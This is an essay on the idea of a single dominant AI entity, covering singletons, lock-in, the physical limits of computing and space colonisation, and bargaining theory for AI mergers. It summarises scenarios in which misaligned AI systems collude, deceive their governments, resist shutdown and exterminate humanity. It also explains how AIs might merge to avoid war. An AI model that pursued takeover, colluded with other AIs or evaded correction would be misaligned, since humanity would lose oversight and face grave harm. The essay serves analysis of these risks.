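# A Single Digital Entity Controlling All Matter and Computation: Merger, Permanence and the Fate of Human Values

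## What a single dominant digital entity would be

A small literature on the very long-run future, mostly by philosophers, economists and computer scientists, discusses the idea that artificial intelligence could end in one dominant agent. In the full version of this idea, AI systems merge with or displace one another until a single entity remains. That entity then permanently uses all the matter and energy it can reach for ends that humans would not have chosen.

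AI 2027, a scenario from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes one such entity in detail. By 2028 in the story, the two leading superhuman systems are Agent-5, which belongs to an American company, and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2. Neither has the goals its developers intended, and their goals also differ from each other's. To avoid fighting, in 2029 they propose a treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The two governments believe that Consensus-1 will serve their nations, but its goals are a compromise between those of the two AI systems. Factories and solar panels spread over land and sea, Consensus-1 kills off humanity with biological weapons in mid-2030, and by 2035 its machines have launched trillions of tons of planetary material into rings of satellites around the Sun. In AI 2027's summary of this ending, the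 AI also sends out Von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from whatever they find.

This is a story, and it is no stronger as evidence than the arguments behind each step. It ends at a few trillion tons, around a billionth of the Earth's mass, so the claim that such an entity would go on to use everything is an extrapolation beyond the story.

In a merger, two systems hand their resources to one successor whose goals are an agreed mix of their own. Mergers are easiest to describe for agents with a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical value. Such an agent acts to make the expected value as high as it can. For example, an agent that values outcome A at 10, B at 4 and C at 0 would choose a coin toss between A and C over a guaranteed B, because the toss has an expected value of 5. Two utility functions can be combined into one, and the writer Wei Dai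 has argued that this would make merging much easier for AI systems than for people. Advanced AI systems may not have such well-defined goals, however. Agent-4, the forerunner of Agent-5 in the story, has competing drives to keep doing AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown.

The idea predates digital computers. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), minds from many worlds join telepathically into one cosmic mind. Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956) follows a series of ever larger computers until human minds have fused with the last one, which outlives the stars. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world dominated by self-improving machines, as different from the living world as life is from lifeless chemistry. Later writers use the term "singleton", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's short note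 *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a philosophy journal in 2006.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition is relative to the domain, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within its reach, and many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another.

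A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, need not be one mind. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also counts two cases with no ruler. In one, advanced cultures all converge on the same values. In the other, a moral code requires its followers to favour one another, so once enough people keep the code and can spot those who don't, everyone else has a selfish reason to join. The definition fits this last case only loosely, because a code can "prevent threats" only to the extent that its followers police one another.

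A single dominant entity need not be hostile or even conspicuous. Bostrom describes a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and that its inhabitants hardly notice from day to day. They could pursue their own goals, as citizens of a liberal democracy do, and could elect the people who set the goals of the whole. LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, notes that at the other extreme a singleton might obliterate the civilisation it came from as soon as it took power. The definition of a singleton specifies who can overrule whom, but not how much matter the entity uses.

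According to Bostrom, any singleton could solve global coordination problems. It could stop an arms race, or a race to colonise space in which the contestants use up the resources they are competing for. The drawback is that everything would then depend on the singleton. When a single state goes bad today, rivals can overtake or invade it, its people can leave, and reformers can look to better-run neighbours as a model. None of these remedies would exist under a bad singleton. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to combine into larger units. His definition does not require permanence, and he says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

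### Four separate claims

The full scenario therefore contains more than the forecast of a singleton. It bundles four claims, and the evidence for each is of a different kind:

- **Emergence:** one agency comes to stand above all others.
- **Absorption:** all the matter and energy within reach goes to use.
- **Permanence:** the outcome, and in particular the values behind it, stays fixed for as long as civilisation lasts.
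- **Alien values:** the goals being served are not ours, and we would not endorse them on reflection.

An entity can become dominant without controlling all matter, becoming permanent or overriding human values. A democratic world republic, for example, could have no rival and still serve human goals, leave the rest of the solar system alone and give its voters the right to dissolve it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a second scenario with more competing AIs, gives a digital example. Three AI systems, two of them with goals hostile to their makers, negotiate a settlement. They design an enforcer, again named Consensus-1, which runs on most of the world's AI chips by the end of 2028. It polices a public arms-control treaty and a secret division of space, with half for one hostile system, a quarter for the other, and a quarter for the system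 that serves the United States and its allies. This Consensus-1 is close to Bostrom's background enforcer because it holds the top position but takes no territory for itself, though the three systems may still use up every star they receive.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) presents an economic model in which colonists absorb star after star without any ruler. They send "seeds" from star to star, nobody can enforce a property right over an unclaimed star, and the first seed to land keeps it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier are those that travel at the highest speed they can sustain. They devote heavy resources to launching seeds, and at the leading edge an average of only one seed per colony survives to found another. Selection, rather than the founders' preferences, then determines how the colonists behave. Hanson (2008) writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple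 Frontier* that how our descendants treat their surroundings depends on how strongly they coordinate.

Hanson's model is a weaker example of absorption than its title suggests. It predicts large regions of unused resources behind the frontier, since few colonists stay behind and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. The selection pressure in the model also depends on colonists travelling in short hops. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's many generations of settlers with long-range colonisation, where a few long jumps give selection far fewer generations to act on.

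People who expect thorough absorption usually expect matter to be turned into computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which does not use the term, Moravec calculated that the solar system could hold 10<sup>30</sup> simulated cities if every 100 atoms stored one bit. For comparison, the visible universe has some 10<sup>22</sup> stars. Absorption could extend at most to the reachable universe, the region that a spacecraft leaving now could eventually reach despite the expansion of space.

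*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes a case of permanence without a singleton. Many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions, and after a while coordination among them becomes impossible for good, so the absence of anyone in charge is permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a related case. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets them first can hold them indefinitely, whether they were originally allocated first come, first served or by auction. All the owners could be human, and they could leave most of their stars untouched.

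Finally, an AI system can have alien values without being dominant. Late in 2027 in the AI Futures Project scenario, two AI systems already have goals that conflict with humanity's, but neither rules anything outright, and they estimate their chance of a successful takeover at 10%. One of them has already been shut down at the company that built it. Many such systems could exist for a long time while people correct or contain them.

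Separating the four claims matters when estimating how likely the full scenario is. Its probability is that of emergence, times that of absorption given emergence, times that of permanence given both, times that of alien values given all three. This cannot exceed the probability of the least likely claim. Multiplying four stand-alone estimates would be a mistake, because the claims are not independent. For example, a singleton has no competitors to force change on it, so permanence is more likely once emergence has happened.

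### What would make an outcome permanent

The obvious threat to the permanence of an entity without rivals is value drift, an unintended change in the goals of an agent or institution over time. Finnveden and colleagues explain why an AI system might be prone to it. Any capable system has to keep learning facts and rules of thumb. This learning need not affect its goals if they are stored in a separate component, such as an explicit utility function. But humans seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if AI systems do the same, new experience could occasionally change their goals. The researchers still think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

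Lock-in is the opposite of drift, but the literature disagrees about what the word means. Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses it to classify existential catastrophes, each of which traps us in a bad set of futures: a world without people, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Finnveden and colleagues quote his definition, in which lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in most important century* uses the term similarly, to mean that whoever holds power, or whichever ideologies dominate, will stay in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years.

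Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if it was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still has to treat things like the weather as random. Human extinction and the scattered waves of colonists both count as lock-in by this definition. Value lock-in is the special case in which all powerful actors end up with values from a much smaller range and are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside it.

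Finnveden and colleagues object to Ord's wording because "impossible to change" always means impossible for somebody, which requires specifying who has which options. That is hard when the beings in question were manufactured with a built-in dislike of certain changes. A population designed to love its constitution could, in one sense, amend it tomorrow, even though it was designed not to want to. The predictive definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the amendment will happen. However, they admit that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries and remains open to argument. Both are predictable, but most people would regard only the rash decision as a disaster.

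MacAskill calls their definition of lock-in the best he knows, but he prefers to speak of path-dependence. "Lock-in" suggests a state with no exit, and he thinks that in some of the most important cases the people in power could change their minds and reshape society but never do. He also wants to cover futures that keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China becomes the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives, its system of government might change greatly over the following centuries, but which country it was could still affect how well the distant future goes.

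MacAskill counts an effect as path-dependent if it could easily have failed to happen, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future will be. This makes permanence a matter of degree, with no sharp line between a lock-in event and an ordinary turning point. It also makes the permanence claim easier to defend, because the fact that a singleton could always change course is not a reason to think it would. MacAskill notes that even a world dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values. He still counts the dictatorship as path-dependent, because a dictator may well want to entrench himself and would never have to hear an opposing argument.

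## Physics: how much matter and computation one entity could use

Physics is most directly relevant to the absorption claim because it limits how much matter and computation any entity could use, whatever its goals. It also matters for emergence, since a singleton needs one agency at the top, whose orders cannot travel faster than light.

### From the planet to its star

Heat limits how much computing a planet can hold. Almost all the energy a computer draws ends up as heat, and a planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount away. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so machines that released an extra 1%, about 65 times the power humanity now uses, would warm the planet by about 0.7°C. Machines that released as much heat as Earth absorbs would warm it by more than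 50°C, even before any feedback from melting ice or water vapour.

An entity indifferent to life could let the planet get hotter, as long as its own hardware kept working. It would still run short of fuel. Fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in the oceans would yield only as much energy as the Sun gives off in half a day.

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, about two billion times what falls on Earth. An entity would have to spread out its hardware to use that much power. In a mailing-list message titled *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) objected that a "Jupiter brain", the popular idea of a computer the size of a giant planet, would melt if it used a star's full power. A body of Jupiter's size would have to reach about 18,000°C to radiate that much heat, roughly three times the temperature of the Sun's surface. A cloud of collectors at Mercury's distance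 from the Sun could stay at a few hundred degrees because it would have some 700,000 times as much area to radiate from.

### What physics allows a kilogram to compute

The physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information at absolute temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per degree) and ln 2 is about 0.69. Because the laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state, the information in an erased bit must end up elsewhere, in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules per bit, so the Sun's whole output could power roughly 10<sup>47</sup> erasures a second.

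Landauer's limit, however, applies to erasing information, not to all computing. A NOT operation, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information and is reversible, because its input can be worked out from its output. An AND operation loses information because three different pairs of inputs all give 0. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible operations, so in principle a computer need not give off heat. In practice every machine makes errors, and correcting them means erasing bits, which gives off heat.

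A separate limit applies to a computer's speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least πħ/(2*E*) of time to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass could serve as energy for computing, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second on about 10<sup>31</sup> bits.

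A real machine is unlikely to get near this limit. Its memory would be a plasma at over half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in every 10<sup>10</sup> operations, clearing those errors would take 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun produces. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also argues that gravity lowers the limit, by three orders of magnitude for parallel computing and nine for serial.

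Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a better guide. With one bit stored on each atomic nucleus and operations driven by normal electromagnetic forces, a kilogram could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. At that speed, an entity would run out of power long before it ran out of matter. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the Sun's entire output could run only about 13,000 tonnes of such material. An entity that wanted the rest of the solar system would therefore mostly use it for things other than fast processors, such as fuel, memory, radiators, or machines that run slowly or reversibly.

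Lloyd also did the calculation for the whole observable universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. He treats every particle as storing bits and every interaction as an operation, and finds that the universe can have performed no more than 10<sup>120</sup> operations on 10<sup>90</sup> bits since it began. Counting gravity raises the number of bits to 10<sup>120</sup>. These figures describe how much the universe has "computed" simply by existing, not how much of it anyone could take over and program.

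### Dismantling Mercury and launching the probes

The best-known study of how an entity might acquire that much matter is *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013). Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how hard it would be for humans to colonise every reachable galaxy, in order to judge how puzzling it is that we see no sign of other civilisations. They assumed that whatever happens in nature can also happen under human control, and that machines can take over any task, including building more machines.

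Armstrong and Sandberg's plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch material into orbit, where it becomes mirrors and generators that beam power back to the mines. The result is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors that together catch most of a star's light. They assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, that half of the planet is suitable for making collectors, and that turning rock into working collectors takes five years.

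Growth is very fast on these numbers because each square kilometre of collectors can lift enough rock in a year to make on the order of a hundred more. Mercury is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. The exact assumptions matter little, since a less efficient process would need only a few more doublings. But the whole loop must run without people, and nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself from raw rock.

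A complete swarm of collectors inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth in the dark. Leaving open the band through which sunlight reaches Earth over the year would reduce the collecting area by less than 1%, so whoever built the swarm could spare the planet and lose little energy. Whether they did would depend entirely on their goals.

The next step is to launch Von Neumann probes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the replicator, the part of the probe that does the copying, has a mass of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build a large solar-powered structure. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a detailed design from 1980. The swarm powers electromagnetic guns that launch the probes, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down on arrival.

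Braking is the expensive part, because the fuel needed rises extremely steeply with speed. To stop a 30-gram replicator with a fusion rocket takes a 20-kilogram probe at half the speed of light, a 14-tonne probe at 80%, and a probe of over a billion tonnes at 99%. The study therefore pairs each speed with a different rocket:

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies within reach | Time at the swarm's full power |
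|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 4 billion | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for the fusion probes. With 500-tonne replicators, the launches would take about 900 to 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale.

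Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes would have to leave for each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive, and they plan for 40. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. If dangerous specks were ten times as common, the same formula would give hundreds of trillions of probes per galaxy, and they concede that leaving our own small group of galaxies would become problematic. Shielding might help, but they don't rely on it. Their calculations make a strong case that energy would not be the obstacle, but are much weaker evidence that a 30-gram machine could survive billions of years in space and then build a civilisation.

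### The edge of the reachable universe

Even perfect probes could reach only some galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies now up to 16.5 billion light years away. That region holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those we can see. His total is well above the 4.1 billion in the table, partly because he assumes travel at the speed of light and partly because he counts fainter galaxies.

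The reachable region shrinks quickly as travel speed falls. A craft that maintains a tenth of the speed of light can travel only a tenth as far as light in any direction, so it can reach only a thousandth of the volume. A craft that coasts reaches even less, because the expansion of space slows it.

The reachable universe loses about three galaxies a year, or one part in five billion of the total. According to Ord, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies and a delay of a billion years about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. The only physical reason to hurry is therefore that a rival might reach the galaxies first, and an entity without rivals could spend millions of years deciding what to do with the universe while losing almost none of it.

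An entity that reached a galaxy might also be unable to use most of its matter. About 98% of the matter in the reachable universe is either dark matter, which we have very little idea how to handle, or gas so thin that it may be impossible to collect. Stars account for much of the remaining 2%, but they turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7% of the matter's mass as light, so an entity that could do this might prefer to take stars apart rather than surround them with collectors. The usable share of reachable matter could therefore be anything from a tiny fraction to most of it, and we can't determine which from current physics.

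These figures assume that the energy driving the expansion stays constant over time, as in the standard model of cosmology. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on this model. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there would be no limit to the number of reachable galaxies. If it instead grew strong enough, it would tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving any civilisation much less time.

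### Why a very large entity could not think as one

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, examines how physics limits the density, speed, size, heat and internal communication of very large computers. One of his designs, Zeus, is a 9,000-kilometre sphere of almost solid diamond-like material. More than 99.9% of its volume must be used for connections between processors, even though only 1% of those connections are long-range.

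Signal delay is harder to overcome through engineering than bulk. The blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* compares the time a signal takes to cross a computer with the time one of its parts takes to complete a processing step. In the human brain, signals take up to 100 milliseconds to cross and neurons fire at most about 100 times a second. A neuron therefore completes no more than about ten steps during a crossing, which is few enough for the whole brain to work on one thing.

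In a swarm of processors around the Sun, light would take about 1,000 seconds to cross Earth's orbit, and a processor running a billion steps a second would complete a trillion steps in that time. By the time an idea from one side reaches the other, the side that sent it may have done the equivalent of years of further work. Lloyd's calculation shows that a small computer has the same problem if its hardware is fast enough. In his one-litre computer, each bit could flip about 10<sup>10</sup> times while a signal crossed the box.

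An entity could still think as a single mind if it slowed down. A signal takes ten times as long to cross the brain as the brain takes to complete one step. To match that ratio, a computer the size of Earth's orbit would have to take 100 seconds over each step, and a thought that takes a person one second would last almost three hours. Across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, the same thought would take a million years. The local parts could still run at full speed, so they would make any decisions that couldn't wait.

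A galaxy-wide entity could therefore have one set of goals, one body of law and a shared but out-of-date store of knowledge, but each region would have to do its own thinking. This could still count as a singleton, since Bostrom's definition includes orders held together by common values or rules. It would be more like a very uniform civilisation than one giant mind, and it would stay uniform only if its goals stayed the same when copied between distant colonies.

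The expansion of the universe eventually makes even slow agreement between galaxies impossible. Ord finds that neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before expansion cuts them off. But a probe that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years, half the radius of the reachable universe, can never return or get a reply home. About seven-eighths of the reachable volume lies beyond that distance. A guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast suggests that we may want to settle some things that should be true for all our descendants before they become too dispersed to coordinate.

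A central power would have the same reason to act early. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a dissident group could flee so fast that nobody would ever catch it. To prevent this, the central power would have to send its own probes everywhere first to police those galaxies, even if it had no other use for them. It would then control almost all matter while using very little of it.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

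Landauer's formula seems to imply that an entity could do far more computation with the same resources by waiting. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero today. By Ord's figures, space will be a trillion times colder in 500 billion years, and after about 1.4 trillion years its temperature will settle at a minimum of around 10<sup>-30</sup> degrees. The same store of energy would then be enough to erase some 10<sup>30</sup> times as many bits as it would now.

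Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković built on this in 2017 with the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It proposes that advanced civilisations may have gathered resources early and then gone quiet until the universe is cold enough, which would explain why we don't see them. Ord adds that if temperature is the limit, distant galaxies would add little to a shared calculation. They would have to send their results within 150 billion years, while space is still relatively warm, and a billion of them might contribute only as much as a single galaxy could compute later on its own. He also warns that hardware might not work at such low temperatures, and that it would have to run extremely slowly because each erased bit would warm it up.

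In a 2019 reply, Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel argue that the hypothesis treats the cold background of space as the only place to put the disorder that erasing data creates. The universe today is full of systems far from maximum disorder, and these can absorb it too, much as blank tape can take unwanted data. Each bit erased uses up one bit of their order, and that rate doesn't improve as space gets colder. While such systems last, a civilisation would therefore gain nothing by waiting, though in the very distant future the background might be the only place left.

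The reply is convincing on the physics, because *kT* ln 2 is the energy needed to dump a bit of disorder into surroundings at temperature *T*, and not every erasure requires it. The reply also removes the basis for Ord's comparison between one late galaxy and a billion early ones. For the absorption claim, this means that an entity that wants to compute would have good reason to start early and gather matter before stars burn it up.

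Neither strategy lets anything last forever. Krauss and Starkman (2000) conclude in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that every civilisation will eventually end if expansion keeps accelerating as the standard cosmological model predicts. A "permanent" singleton could at best last an immensely long but finite time.

### Other civilisations

Everything so far assumes that the reachable universe contains no other civilisations. Armstrong and Sandberg ran their equations backwards and found that if civilisations had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, probes from 2.6 million galaxies could have reached us by now. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number would be 388 million. The lack of visitors suggests that expanding civilisations are rare.

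Our not seeing any expanding civilisations doesn't show that there are none. Ord explains that a civilisation spreading at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to us when we first saw it. A faster one would give us less warning, and one spreading at near the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we noticed it.

Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson proposed a model of such civilisations in 2021. It assumes that life must pass several very unlikely steps to reach our level. The chance of having passed them all rises steeply with time, and many stars will burn for trillions of years, so most civilisations ought to appear long after today. The researchers explain our early arrival by supposing that some civilisations, which they call "loud", expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new ones from arising there.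 A species like ours can therefore appear only before the universe fills up.

Hanson and colleagues fit their model to the number of hard steps suggested by Earth's history, the date of our own appearance, and the absence of visibly transformed regions in the sky. That absence implies that loud civilisations expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. The researchers estimate that such civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the highest figure is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord estimates physics alone would allow.

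The model assumes that our date of arrival is typical of civilisations that might expand, but we have only one example. If the number of hard steps is small and planets don't stay habitable for long, we are not especially early, and there is less need for a deadline to explain our date. If the model is right, a single entity from Earth would control everything only up to a border with others like it, and it could hold that border indefinitely only if star systems are easier to defend than to take.

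## Bargaining theory: whether separate AI systems would merge

If several AI systems became powerful at about the same time, one could take control by defeating the others. Wei Dai proposed that they might instead merge peacefully into a single system because each expects to gain from it. Bargaining theory, which studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement, helps explain when such a deal would be attractive and what could prevent it.

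### Why a merger might be cheaper than trade

Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses when managers and employees pursue their own interests rather than the owners'. A company always has agency costs because the people it employs have interests of their own.

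Two AI systems would have the same choice, but Dai thought they could escape the agency costs. They would build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their two utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. This successor would have no private interests, so nobody would need to supervise it. The two AIs would only have to check, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goals. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

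The argument is strongest for agents that care about the distant future. Suppose that trade wastes 1% of output every year and that a merger would use up five years' output as a one-time loss. The merger would make up for that loss after 500 years, which is a long time for a company but almost nothing for an entity that expects to last billions of years. An AI that cared mainly about the next decade would have little reason to merge.

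Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can modify themselves. A group of them could agree to rewrite their goals into one common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the agreement. Groups could keep combining until only two remained, leaving no third party for the last agreement. The process might therefore stop just short of a singleton.

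This limit doesn't apply directly to AIs that can both inspect a jointly built successor, but they would have a similar problem when they handed over their assets. If one AI transferred everything first, it would be at the other's mercy. They could make the transfer in small instalments so that neither ever risked much, but this would fail if a slight lead were enough to win a war.

### Military strength and the terms of the deal

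The two AIs also have to agree on the weights. In one version of what writers on AI risk call a "values handshake", the AIs base the weights on a forecast of who would win a war. Suppose AI A would have a 70% chance of beating AI B, and the fighting would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. War would give A an average of 56% of the original resources and B an average of 24%. Both would do better with a merger that devoted 70% of the resources to A's goals and 30% to B's.

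A treaty that divided territory in the same proportions would also avoid the war. But if one AI's goals required metal and the other's required energy, a merged agent could use each resource where it was most useful, without trade. It would also have no internal division for a third power to exploit.

The political scientist James Fearon worked out the general form of this bargain for states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why rational leaders ever fight when both sides could avoid the costs of war by agreeing to its likely result in advance. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Let *p* be the probability that A would win a war, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the costs of war to A and B. A can expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share of the prize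 lies between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

In the example with two AIs, the costs are 0.14 for A and 0.06 for B, so any share for A between 56% and 76% would be better for both than war. Such a range always exists if both sides know the true probability of victory, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize as finely as they like. But military strength doesn't determine a unique deal within the range, so the two AIs would still have 20 percentage points to bargain over.

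Fearon finds two main reasons why rational parties might fight anyway. One is private information. Suppose two parties can either agree on how to split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for all of it. If both know their chances are even, each expects $30 from fighting and will accept any split that gives it more. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both.

Talking might not resolve the disagreement, because both parties have reasons to exaggerate their strength or to conceal it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make real concessions. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more than Russia did about the quality of the Japanese army, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it. Explaining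 how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

The other reason is that the parties may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose that whoever strikes first in the $100 example wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either party, so each needs at least $55 to keep the peace, and $100 is not enough for both. An even split would be better for both than an open fight, but neither could trust the other to stick to it. The advantage of surprise rules out peace altogether in this example, but Fearon doubts that it often does. He thinks it more often shrinks the range of workable deals, which makes other causes of war harder to overcome.

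*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a LessWrong post, argues that both of Fearon's reasons for war, especially the inability to commit, contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war in a race for advanced AI. A party that expects its rival to pull ahead can't rely on a promise the rival will later have no reason to keep.

A completed merger would solve the commitment problem because neither original AI would have any assets left to break the deal with. But the AIs would still have to get through the negotiation and the handover without one attacking the other. They might be better than states at overcoming the problem of private information, since an AI could in principle let others inspect its code. But inspection would expose its weaknesses as well as its strengths, so it might have the same reason for secrecy that Japan had in 1904.

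### How a merged AI could neglect one of its goals

A merged AI that maximises a weighted average of two goals won't necessarily divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and the other staples, and each one's utility equals the share of the universe's resources that goes to its product. If *x* is the paperclip share, a merged AI with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would maximise 0.7*x* + 0.3(1 − *x*). This total rises with *x*, so the merged AI would make only paperclips, and the staple AI would never agree to the merger.

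The same weights would produce a 70–30 split if each AI's utility grew with the logarithm of its share, so that every doubling of the share added the same amount of utility. The merged AI would then maximise 0.7 ln *x* + 0.3 ln(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share devoted to the first AI's goals, and this is highest when *x* is 0.7. AIs without such diminishing returns would have to write the split into the merged AI's goals.

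Two months after proposing mergers, Dai described a case in which no split could satisfy both parties. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other AI has the same goal for staples. Both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

An AI that maximised the sum of these utilities would pursue whichever goal had the better chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. If the two AIs knew the chances in advance, the one with the less likely goal would refuse to merge. Dai argued that that AI should agree only if the merger gave it close to a 50% chance of success.

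An agreed lottery could give it that chance. Suppose the two AIs working together would have a 90% chance of reaching the paperclip target or an 80% chance of reaching the staple target, while a war would leave each with only a 30% chance. If a coin toss decided which target to pursue, the paperclip AI would have a 45% chance of success and the staple AI a 40% chance, so both would prefer the coin toss to war.

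But an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to toss the coin, because in standard decision theory a gamble between two outcomes can never be worth more than the better outcome. Dai inferred that two rational AIs might be willing to merge only into an AI that was irrational by this standard. He concluded that the standard theory was designed for individuals and that AIs representing groups might need a broader idea of rationality.

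The successor need not be irrational after the draw, though. The mathematician Andrew Critch included a lottery of this kind in his model of two parties that jointly create a machine (*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, 2017). Before the machine receives any information, it can generate a random number to choose between two plans, and it then follows the chosen plan permanently. In Dai's example, the successor would become an ordinary maximiser of either paperclips or staples as soon as it made the draw.

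Fearon doubts that indivisible prizes cause many wars, partly because rivals can hold a lottery instead. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts and avoid fighting one another. But a lottery settles a dispute only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A has a 70% chance of winning a war, and the two sides agree to a draw that A will win with the same probability. If A attacks whenever it loses the draw, its chance of getting the prize rises to 91%, and B's falls from 30% to 9%. B would therefore refuse to take part. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility should count as a commitment problem. AIs could solve it by handing over their assets before the draw, so that the loser would have nothing left to fight with.

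### What happens when the AIs disagree about the facts

Dai's second example shows that AIs might refuse to merge because their beliefs differ. Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which each AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility. The contents of the safe are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure it knows the combination, but they have different combinations in mind because they started with different priors (the probabilities an agent assigns before it sees any evidence).

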